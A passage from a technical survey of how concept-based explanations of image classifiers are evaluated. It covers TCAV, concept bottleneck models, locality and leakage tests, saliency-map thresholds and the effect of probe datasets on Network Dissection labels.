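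Kim and colleagues found that, in two widely used image classifiers, the "fire engine" class was sensitive to red, "zebra" to stripes and "dumbbell" to arms. "Apron" was sensitive to a direction for "female", although neither network had a "female" category.

Any two sets of images can produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain each CAV, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a "dotted" CAV that had a high score for zebras. But the test can only remove CAVs that give inconsistent results. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, all 500 CAVs could encode grass as well as stripes.

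### What the TCAV score assumes

The TCAV score measures how often a class score rises with a small step along $v$. To conclude that stripes matter for zebras, we also have to assume that $v$ represents "striped". Kim and colleagues checked this mainly by eye, apart from an experiment with captioned pictures. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. The vector evidently reflected business clothing, which often appears with CEOs but is not part of the concept.

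Some concepts may not have a direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, imagine a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The tigers and zebras could occupy opposite corners of the activation space, with the lions and cows in the other two. A flat boundary can separate any one animal from another, but none can put both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. They instead draw a curved boundary around the concept and report the share of a class's images that fall inside. This share shows whether the network's activations for zebras resemble those for striped things, but not whether changing the stripes would change the zebra score.

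If a concept has no direction, a probe for it would have low accuracy, which would alert the researcher to the problem, but a probe that has learned the wrong thing can still have high accuracy.

### Vectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much accuracy a probe can reach without learning its concept. They used a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, the labelled images behind Network Dissection. For "horse", the procedure was:

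1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse pictures.
3. Train a second probe with these false positives in place of the horse pictures.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training images contain no horses. Yet over the 148 concepts, these false-positive probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. They had about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing.

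The two vectors for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Images generated to strongly activate the "car" vector contained plants and stretches of road. The plants and road mostly disappeared when the researchers subtracted the part that the vector shared with its false-positive counterpart.

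The experiment shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a vector represents its concept, but not that the ordinary probes learned only background. The second probe was trained on images selected using the first, so some similarity was inevitable. Images without the concept can also have features that help identify it. The false positives for "dog" seem to have features of living animals in general, and fur and four legs are legitimately useful for recognising a dog.

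### Three measures to use beside accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three further measures. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the background of each test image has been swapped for a random image without the concept. If $\tilde x_i$ is the altered image and $c_i$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, then over $M$ images

$$\text{hard accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[v \cdot f_l(\tilde x_i) + b > 0] = c_i\,\big]$$

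A probe that recognises horses by the pasture around them should fail on a picture of a horse in a kitchen. On pictures like this, the standard probe's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55, barely above chance. Some of the drop may be due to how unusual the pictures are.

The segmentation score measures how much of the probe's evidence comes from the object. In a convolutional layer with $H \times W$ positions, the probe's output is a sum over positions, so each position's contribution is known exactly:

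$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{k} v_{k,h,w}\, z_{k,h,w}$$

where $k$ runs over the channels. The score keeps the positive contributions, $\phi^+$, and finds the share that falls inside the object's mask $m$, averaged over $N$ images:

$$\text{segmentation score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{h,w} m_{i,h,w}\, \phi^+_{i,h,w}}{\sum_{h,w} \phi^+_{i,h,w}}$$

If four positions contribute 2, 1, 1 and −1, and only the first is on the horse, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. This is the relevance mass score applied to a probe. The study gives no chance level, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing probes on the same images.

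Augmentation robustness measures whether a vector reacts to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If $\Delta z_i$ is the change in activations for image $i$, then

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert}$$

Suppose flipping an image changes two activations by (3, 4), and the vector is (0.6, −0.8). The change has length 5 and its dot product with the vector is −1.4, so the robustness for this image is 1 − 1.4/5 = 0.72.

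Robustness is the weakest of the three measures, because a meaningless vector gets an excellent score. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the images are the usual size, the layer in this study has about 100,000 activations, and a random direction would have a robustness of about 0.997. The actual vectors scored between 0.908 and 0.998.

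### The trade-off in vectors trained on masks

If probes learn too much background, one remedy is to train them on masks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted $v$ so that the contribution at each position predicts whether the object is there, and they call the result a Segmentation-CAV. The table compares it with a standard probe and with an equal mixture of the two vectors. A "pooled" probe uses the same weight for a channel at every position.

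| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Trained on masks | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Mixture | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Standard, pooled | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Trained on masks, pooled | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Mixture, pooled | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Training on masks lowers ordinary accuracy by 20 points and raises hard accuracy by 4. For "car", the standard vector responded to wheels and road, while the mask-trained one responded to shiny metal. Shiny metal covers more of a car than the wheels do, so it predicts the mask better, but many other things are also shiny. A vector's responses can therefore fall mostly on the object even when the vector is poor at detecting whether the object is present. The mixture matches the standard vector's ordinary accuracy and is better on the other two measures.

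Pooling improved all three scores for the standard probe, although it leaves far fewer weights to fit. Without pooling, a probe can give the same feature different weights depending on where it appears. Many of the "building" vectors trained without pooling relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests that the photograph was taken outdoors. Pooled probes relied on those corners much less.

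No vector passed the hard test convincingly, since the best hard accuracy was only 0.61. Hard accuracy tests only for dependence on backgrounds, so it would not reveal that a "horse" vector depends on saddles. The segmentation score works only for concepts with an outline, which rules out "greyscale photograph", and it favours mask-trained vectors, which were trained for nearly the same goal. The main experiments used one network, one layer and object concepts from one dataset. Vectors for the same concept can also differ between probe datasets.

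A flawed vector can still give sensible TCAV scores. The researchers computed the score of a "dog" vector for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. However the vector was trained, the scores averaged about 0.7 for dog breeds and were mostly near 0.5 for other categories. But in several late layers, dog breeds did not stand out from other categories, even though probes usually separate concepts at least as well in later layers as in earlier ones. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can therefore produce a worse explanation.

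### Concept bottleneck models

A CAV describes a finished network, and nothing guarantees that the network uses the concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes classifiers with the form

$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ turns the image into one number per concept and $f$ predicts the answer from those numbers alone. A bird classifier might first predict "striped wing" and "curved beak", and then the species. The design also lets a person correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. Task accuracy measures the final answers, and concept accuracy measures the predicted concepts.

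There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits $f$ on the true concept labels, and sequential training fits it on the predictions of an already trained $g$. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the task error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error.

The bottleneck doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because a number labelled "wing pattern" may contain information about something else.

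Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* with knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten medical findings. They trained models with only one finding in the bottleneck and compared them with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from that finding's true value. If the number in the bottleneck carried only that finding, the model should do no better than the oracle. But the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracles, so the number also carried other information about the grade. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the oracles', because their training does not reward $g$ for passing on the grade.

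### Why accurate concepts can come from the wrong place

Most research on concept bottleneck models uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph originally had its own concept labels from one annotator. To reduce errors, researchers usually take a majority vote within each species and give all its photographs the same labels for 112 concepts. A model that recognises the species could therefore infer every label from the species alone and reach 100% concept accuracy, even when a branch hides the bird's tail.

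*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that species-level concept labels agree with the labels for individual photographs for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The paper's standard concept bottleneck model reached 94.8% concept accuracy on the species-level labels, probably in part by predicting what is typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows. A model that predicted only what the photograph shows could still score above 82%, since some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes.

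They also trained classifiers to identify the species from the photographs' own concept labels. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the concept bottleneck model. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because graded concept scores can hold more detail than yes-or-no labels, but most of it seems to come from information outside the relevant body part. When the researchers replaced a ResNet-50 with a network that computes each concept score from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, the species accuracy achievable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, so choosing between the networks by concept accuracy would have favoured the ResNet-50, which can use the whole image.

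### Saliency maps for concepts

Computing a saliency map for a concept instead of the class is one way to check where the concept's score comes from. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and that the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. The leg result held for three saliency methods and for both jointly and independently trained models. The evidence is a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models.

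*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used another saliency method and found that the bird's eye was important for many different concepts. A map for "eye colour" that highlights the eye may therefore not be specific to that concept. Comparing a concept's map with the maps for other concepts, as well as with its own labelled region, can reveal this problem.

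### Testing whether models respect locality

Changing the image gives more direct evidence than a saliency map. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside this region leave the concept's score alone. Their leakage measure searches for the most damaging change outside the region:

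$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{x'} |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts, and $x'$ must match $x$ inside the region of concept $j$. A leakage of 1 means that such changes can swing every concept score from one extreme to the other.

The first experiment used simple drawings with a triangle or a square at each location. The shapes were independent of one another, so the models could not learn to predict one shape from another. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly, yet every leakage score was at least 0.4, and models with seven layers scored above 0.9, which is almost total leakage.

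Leakage is a worst case, found by searching for changes that may never occur in practice. The masking test is more realistic: it hides either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept, and measures the average change in the concept's score. In a local model, the score should change a lot when the concept's own region is hidden and very little when the unrelated one is. The table includes the concept embedding model, a newer design that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number.

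| Images | Model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds (CUB) | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB) | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On birds, hiding the relevant part had barely more effect than hiding another part. For example, the model could still predict the colour of a hidden tail, presumably from the rest of the bird. By contrast, the standard model for simple shapes had nearly ideal results on the masking test but the worst possible leakage, 1.000. Its scores normally depend on the right shape, but they can be manipulated by changing the image outside the relevant region.

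Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models, among others, partly because of their lower leakage (0.724 on the shapes). The masking results don't support this advice, because on the shapes these models responded almost equally to relevant and irrelevant changes. The advice to train on more varied combinations of concepts has better support. If red fruit in the training images is always round, nothing in those images requires a model to learn "red" and "round" separately.

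Computing each concept score from a single image patch does not guarantee that the model uses the right part of the object. The patch-based network of Saralajew and colleagues works this way, so no saliency method is needed to locate the source of a score. They counted a hit when the patch was within 15% of the bird's bounding-box diagonal from the labelled body part. When every bird of a species had the same concept labels, the hit rate was 80% for head concepts but 18% for body concepts. The head is a good clue to the species, so the network could use it to predict wing and tail concepts too. With labels for individual photographs, the rates were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

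Blurring parts of the bird confirmed the pattern. With species labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by 0.135. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the concept scores barely reflected the evidence that had changed the prediction.

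### Are the important concepts in the picture?

CAVs can turn a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. This post-hoc model measures how far an image's activations point along each concept's vector, and a final layer learns to predict the class from these measurements. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested such a model on CUB with two measures of individual explanations.

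If $\hat u_j$ is the image's value for concept $j$ and $\theta_{jk}$ is the weight from that concept to the predicted class $k$, the concept contributes $\theta_{jk}\hat u_j$ to the class score. The concept existence metric ranks the concepts by contribution and finds the share of the top $l$ that the image's labels mark as present:

$$\text{existence}_l = \frac{\text{number of the top } l \text{ concepts present in the image}}{l}$$

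The most important concept was present in only 55.4% of correctly classified images, and the score over the top five concepts was 45.8%. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat".

These figures understate how well the CAVs themselves detect concepts. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by $\hat u_j$ alone, the top concept was present in 85.4% of correctly classified images. Much of the problem therefore arises when the final layer applies its weights. Some of the counted errors may not be mistakes, because a concept's absence can be good evidence for a class. If an image has a negative value for "white throat" and the weight is also negative, their product is positive and supports the class, but the metric counts the concept as an error. An explanation that lists "white throat" without saying that its absence was the evidence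 would still mislead a reader.

The concept location metric then checks the concept's heatmap, which is the sum of the last layer's channels weighted by the CAV. It keeps the brightest part of the map and counts a hit if the labelled centre of the body part lies inside. Labelled centres are available for 12 body parts, which cover 89 of the 112 concepts. The last column gives the expected score if the bright area were placed at random.

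| Share of the image kept | Hits for the most important concept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

Aysel and colleagues point out that 41% of concept centres are missed even when half the image counts as a hit. The results look worse after rescaling to correct for chance, which gives scores of only 0.05, 0.11 and 0.18. A map that always highlights the middle of the image might score as well.

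### Training concepts to use the right region

In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared twelve concept bottleneck models with a new one that learns from labelled regions. Their location measure, the Concept Trustworthiness Score, places a 90 × 90 pixel window around the peak of a concept's Grad-CAM map and counts a hit if the window touches the labelled region. This is lenient, because the window covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 pixel image and a peak well outside the region can still count as a hit.

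Models that predicted concepts accurately often located them poorly. On PACO-LVIS, a dataset of everyday objects with labelled parts, a concept embedding model had a mean average precision of 86.8% for concepts but a location score of only 52.7%. The new model scored 88.4% for concepts and 83.2% for location.

The clearest evidence that concept precision can fail to reflect a change in location comes from retraining the new model with the same design and concept labels but without its region objectives. On PACO-LVIS, concept precision stayed almost the same, going from 88.5% to 88.2%, while the location score fell from 83.6% to 39.9%. On CUB, precision rose slightly, from 32.0% to 32.8%, while the location score fell from 98.4% to 17.8%.

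A model trained on labelled regions should score well on location, so Yan and colleagues also removed each concept's region and measured how much the concept's score fell. One of their training objectives rewards the model when removing the right region lowers the concept score more than removing another region does. Across the datasets, the average fall ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations with this objective and from 0.10 to 0.84 without it. The location scores changed by about one point at most, so two versions of a model can have nearly identical location scores and still differ considerably in how much they depend on the region. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also combines location scores with a deletion test.

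## How the choice of threshold changes the score

A threshold that marks more of a heatmap makes a chance hit more likely, as in the location test by Aysel and colleagues. The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking of two saliency maps and change the word used to label a unit.

### Where thresholds come in

Researchers usually cut a saliency map in one of three ways. They mark:

- every pixel whose value is at least a fixed fraction of the map's peak, often 0.2
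- every pixel more than one standard deviation above the map's mean
- the top k% of pixels, whatever their values.

The first two rules depend on the pixels' values as well as their order. Squaring every value in a map leaves the order unchanged, but a pixel at 0.4 of the peak falls to 0.16 and drops below a cut-off of 0.2. The standard-deviation rule cannot mark more than half of an image, so its IoU with an object that fills 80% of the picture can't exceed 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The top-k% rule depends only on the order, but it marks the same area however large the object is.

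A threshold turns a unit's activations into "on" and "off". Network Dissection counts the top 0.5% of a unit's activations as "on". Many studies also set a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as a match. Network Dissection uses an IoU of 0.04, and studies that draw boxes around objects usually use 0.5.

### Two maps that swap places

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the reference region covers 20 of them. Map C has its 10 strongest pixels inside the region and the next 30 outside. Map D has 4 of its 10 strongest pixels inside the region and 16 of the next 30.

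| Pixels kept | IoU of map C | IoU of map D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 4/26 = 0.15 |
| 40 | 10/50 = 0.20 | 20/40 = 0.50 |

Map C scores much higher at the first cut-off and much lower at the second. Switching to precision or recall wouldn't settle which map is better, because when two maps keep the same number of pixels, the one with more pixels inside the region has the higher value on all three scores.

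No map could score above 0.50 at either cut-off, because the marked area is half the size of the region at one cut-off and twice its size at the other. Each map therefore gets the highest possible score at one of the two cut-offs.

### Graded and thresholded scores compared

Karagoz and colleagues compared graded and thresholded scores on four datasets: flat drawings of simple shapes, three-dimensional shapes, MRI scans of the brain and CT scans of the chest. They explained a classifier for each dataset with four methods: Grad-CAM; plain gradients; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one; and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a sharper gradient map.

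One study scored every map against four kinds of label (mask, outline, box and point) using IoU, the pointing game, the share of importance inside the region and the Hausdorff distance. It did this once with graded versions of the scores and once after keeping only the top 10% of pixels. It then averaged the standardised scores to rank the four kinds of label for each explanation method.

The rank agreement in the table is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. A value of 0.67 means five out of six pairs of labels stayed in the same order. The last two columns show which explanation method had the highest average score against the masks.

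| Dataset | Rank agreement | Methods whose best label changed | Best method, graded | Best method, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 0.67 | 25% | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Brain MRI | 0.42 | 25% | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| 3D shapes | 0.42 | 50% | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Chest CT | −0.17 | 75% | Plain gradients | Plain gradients |

Changing the threshold would therefore change which explanation method someone chooses on two of the four datasets. On the 3D shapes, Integrated Gradients fell from first place to third.

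The changes in the best label are harder to interpret. The standardised scores compare the four explanation methods, so a method's "best" label is the one on which it does best relative to the other methods, even if it overlaps poorly with that label. Some changes come from near ties. On the CT scans, Integrated Gradients had graded averages of 0.47, 0.46, 0.44 and 0.35 for the four kinds of label, and only 50 test scans had labels. When Karagoz and colleagues resampled those scans, the mask stayed among the method's top two labels in only 65% of the samples.

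The two sets of scores also differ in ways other than the threshold. For example, the thresholded Hausdorff distance uses distances in both directions between the map and the region, while the graded version uses only distances from the region to the map.

### Which scores are stable

Karagoz and colleagues tried ten cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of pixels. For each combination of method, label and score, they plotted the average score against the share of pixels kept. They called a curve stable from the point where its distance from its final value stayed within 5% of the curve's range.

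The pointing game was the most stable score. Most of its curves were flat from the first cut-off, as we would expect, since cutting a map doesn't move its peak. Nearly all the exceptions were on the brain scans, where many curves didn't settle until the cut-off reached 15% to 30%.

The Hausdorff distance varied most, although a distance in pixels naturally varies more than a score capped at 1. IoU and precision were in between. On the brain scans, no IoU curve settled until at least 75% of the pixels were included, and some never settled. On the CT scans, none of the IoU curves for Integrated Gradients settled. Overlap scores were generally more stable for compact maps than for diffuse ones, which lose their many weak pixels at a strict cut-off.

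Stability in this sense isn't always a good sign. When all the pixels are kept, IoU equals the region's share of the picture, whatever the map looks like. In the example with 100 pixels, that value is 0.20, and map C's score has already fallen to it with 40 pixels kept. A curve that levels off with 75% or 90% of the pixels kept is probably close to this value, which doesn't depend on the explanation.

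Point labels also gave stable IoU scores, but only because the labels are so small. On the flat shapes, a point label is a disc of 13 pixels in an image of 50,176. Even the strictest cut-off keeps about 500 pixels, so IoU can't exceed 0.03 at any of the ten cut-offs.

### Lower activations of a unit

Network Dissection and the formula search that followed it use only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues repeated the formula search on 100 units with cut-offs from the top 0.5% to the top 50%. As the cut-off became more lenient, fewer labels named objects and more named colours. By contrast, Bau and colleagues found that changing the other cut-off, the pass mark of 0.04, did not affect their ranking of networks.

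Part of the shift towards colours might be due to size, because IoU favours concepts that cover about as much of the image as the unit's active area. La Rosa and colleagues argue that size doesn't fully explain the shift, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average in their dataset. They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different strengths.

To examine this, they grouped each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering method and searched for the best three-concept formula in each range. They call these formulas clustered compositional explanations. The table shows the results for a scene classifier. "Default labels" are formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returns for untrained networks.

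| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest activations have the highest IoU and the least informative labels. Weak activations cover large parts of many images, and so do a few common colours joined by OR, so the two overlap a lot whatever the unit has learned. This overlap probably also explains some of the shift towards colours at lenient cut-offs. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) found the same decline across 512 units, with average IoU falling from 0.219 in the lowest activation range to 0.070 in the highest for masks drawn by people, and from 0.212 to 0.079 for masks from a segmentation model. IoU scores from different activation ranges are therefore not comparable.

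The middle ranges have specific labels that a cut-off at 0.5% misses. Some units respond to the same thing throughout their range, such as one that responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Others respond to unrelated things at different strengths, such as one that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when looking only at the top activations, though both figures are subjective.

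The classifier seems to use these weaker activations. Masking each of ranges 2 to 5 separately changed 11.6% to 13.8% of predictions, and masking the lowest range changed 9.7%. However, masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so the strongest activations have a large effect for their number. The result for the lowest range shows that activations can affect predictions even when no concept describes them.

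Examining five ranges requires five searches per unit. The original search took over an hour per unit, but La Rosa and colleagues cut this to under two minutes by skipping most candidate formulas. Splitting the activations more finely added little, since fewer than 30% of the labels were new.

### False alarms at different activation levels

The cut-off also matters if we want to use a labelled unit as a detector. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler studied 64 units in a scene classifier and counted how often each was active on images that did not show its concept. They expressed the cut-off as a share of the unit's maximum activation.

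| Unit label | Any activation | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation (of a road) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Buffet | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

With no cut-off, the "central reservation" unit is nearly useless as a detector because it is active on 95.5% of images that show a central reservation and 85.0% of images that don't. A strict cut-off removes most of the false alarms but must also miss some real examples. The published comparison gives the share of real examples detected only for the loosest cut-off.

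The false-alarm rate is also easy to mistake for the share of detections that are wrong. Dalal and colleagues suggest that when the "buffet" unit is above 20% of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but this would follow only if buffets were common. If 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet, the unit finds at most 84 of them and gives about 1,225 false alarms, so at least 93% of its detections are wrong.

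### The pass mark

Researchers were using saliency maps to find objects before anyone scored explanations this way. In weakly supervised object localisation, they train a classifier on category names alone, keep the pixels of its saliency map that are above a threshold, and draw a box around the largest connected region. The box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the human-drawn box is at least 0.5.

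This pass mark discards a lot of information. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that boxes with an IoU of 1% and 49.9% both score zero. On the CUB bird photographs, IoU was only 73.12%, even though researchers had reported that 98.45% of boxes were correct, which makes the problem look solved.

*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) recommends averaging the results at pass marks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and counting the best match among all the boxes instead of only the box around the largest patch. These changes can affect how far one method leads another. In *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022), the proposed method beat an earlier one by 7.7 points at the single pass mark and by 10.3 points on the averaged score. Averaging takes little extra work,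 but someone still has to choose the three pass marks. Reporting the average or distribution of the IoU values, if they are available, avoids that choice.

### Tuning the threshold on held-out images

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) showed how a fixed cut-off had misled researchers in the field. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM), marked pixels above 0.2 of the map's peak value. Researchers later developed methods meant to make the maps cover more of the object. One group used a cut-off of 0.15, another searched for a good value, and a third picked one after looking at a few examples.

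Reported accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. But some of the later methods produced flatter maps, in which more pixels exceed any fixed fraction of the peak. Their boxes grew even when the maps were no better at separating the object from the background. The boxes were about equally good when each method used its own best cut-off.

Choe and colleagues re-tested CAM and five later methods on three networks and three datasets. They gave every method the same number of labelled images for tuning and scored boxes at the best threshold for each case. CAM averaged 63.8%, and the later methods ranged from 1.1 points below it to 0.2 points above. The gains reported in earlier studies disappeared partly because of thresholds, but also because those studies differed in their training settings and in how much labelled data they used for tuning. The best threshold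 varied considerably between datasets and networks, so a value tuned on one can't safely be reused on another.

To tune the methods fairly, the researchers drew 18,532 boxes on about 10,000 ImageNet-style photographs and collected another 1,000 pictures of birds. The tuning took about 9,000 hours of GPU time. For people who only want to find objects, the labelled images were more useful as training data: a simple model trained directly on them averaged 75.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best method in each case.

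People who want to explain an existing classifier can't take that shortcut, because a new model wouldn't explain the old one. Tuning is also a bigger problem for them than it is in localisation, because it picks the cut-off at which the map looks most like the labelled object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, tuning would choose the cut-off at which the map best matches the boat, and the score would understate how much the classifier relies on water.

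### Averaging over all thresholds

Another remedy is to try every threshold and report the area under the resulting curve. This needs no tuning data and takes little computing time. For datasets with masks, Choe and colleagues compute precision $P$ and recall $R$ at each threshold $\tau_l$ over the pixels of all the images, and combine them into the pixel average precision:

$$PxAP = \sum_l P(\tau_l)\,\big(R(\tau_l) - R(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

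*MinMaxCAM* (2021) adopts this score for masks and the best-threshold score for boxes. Kuroki and Yamasaki instead base their Normalized Region Accuracy on the area under the curve of IoU against the share of pixels kept.

The choice of curve can change which map scores higher, as maps C and D show. Suppose that the region's pixels are spread evenly within each group of pixels, and that the 10 region pixels among map C's last 60 are spread evenly there. The area under the precision–recall curve is then about 0.61 for map C and 0.46 for map D, while the area under the IoU curve is about 0.24 for map C and 0.30 for map D. The precision–recall area gives half of its weight to the first half of the region's pixels, where map C is perfect. The IoU area gives most of its weight to lenient cut-offs, because 60 of the 100 possible cut-offs keep more than 40 pixels.

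Using the area under a curve replaces one explicit choice of threshold with an implicit weighting of many thresholds. These include thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that keeps 90% of the image. Limiting the average to a plausible range would help, but someone would still have to choose that range.

Graded scores, such as the share of importance inside the region, need no threshold, but they are sensitive to a few extreme pixels. They can also rank methods differently from a score averaged over thresholds. For example, Kuroki and Yamasaki compared their method with CLIP-Dissect, which matches single units to concepts. For materials in a ResNet-50, their method scored higher on Normalized Region Accuracy (0.375 against 0.350) but lower on the share of importance inside the region (0.147 against 0.170).

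### Reporting how the ranking changes

Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a thresholded score is and using graded scores alongside it. This requires no extra labels and hardly any extra computing, because the saliency maps already exist. The drawback is that readers get a curve instead of a single number, and may get no overall winner.

Because a flat curve can be uninformative, it is more useful to report whether the maps' ranking stays the same over a sensible range of cut-offs. If one map scores higher throughout that range, the exact cut-off doesn't affect the comparison. If the curves cross, as they do for maps C and D at about 22 pixels, the better map depends on whether the user wants a small area that is almost certainly on the object or a larger one that covers all of it.

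## How the labels and the dataset change the score

Even with a fixed threshold, an agreement score depends on which images the researcher runs through the classifier and who labelled them. Network Dissection labels one unit "pool table" on one set of images and "horse" on another.

### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues took a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), as probe datasets. Both have labels for objects and their parts.

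When an explanation is a weighted sum of labelled concepts, the choice of dataset can change which concepts appear in it. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. The Pascal explanation for "cornfield" included the concepts tyre and dog.

They then ran Network Dissection. With both datasets, 123 units had a label above the usual cut-off of 0.04. The paper's main text counts 60 units with very different labels, and the full list in its appendix marks 69. Here are five of the 123:

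| Unit | Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | 0.082 | Potted plant | 0.194 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |
| 341 | Sea | 0.153 | Boat | 0.076 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The list of 69 includes some related pairs, such as "sea" and "boat", so it overstates the disagreement a little. But most pairs have no obvious connection, and a high IoU doesn't rule out disagreement. For example, someone who had used only Pascal would have considered "bus" an unusually good match for unit 257.

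Perhaps these units respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring each unit's Pascal label on ADE20k and its ADE20k label on Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units responded strongly to both concepts, so they concluded that this did not explain the different labels. However, IoU is a poor test of this when one concept is rare. Unit 239 scored 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k, but it could respond to every horse and still fail the check. Network Dissection always marks 0.5% of the pixels as active, so if horses covered 0.01% of the dataset's pixels, no unit could score above 0.02.

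### Base rates and other differences between datasets

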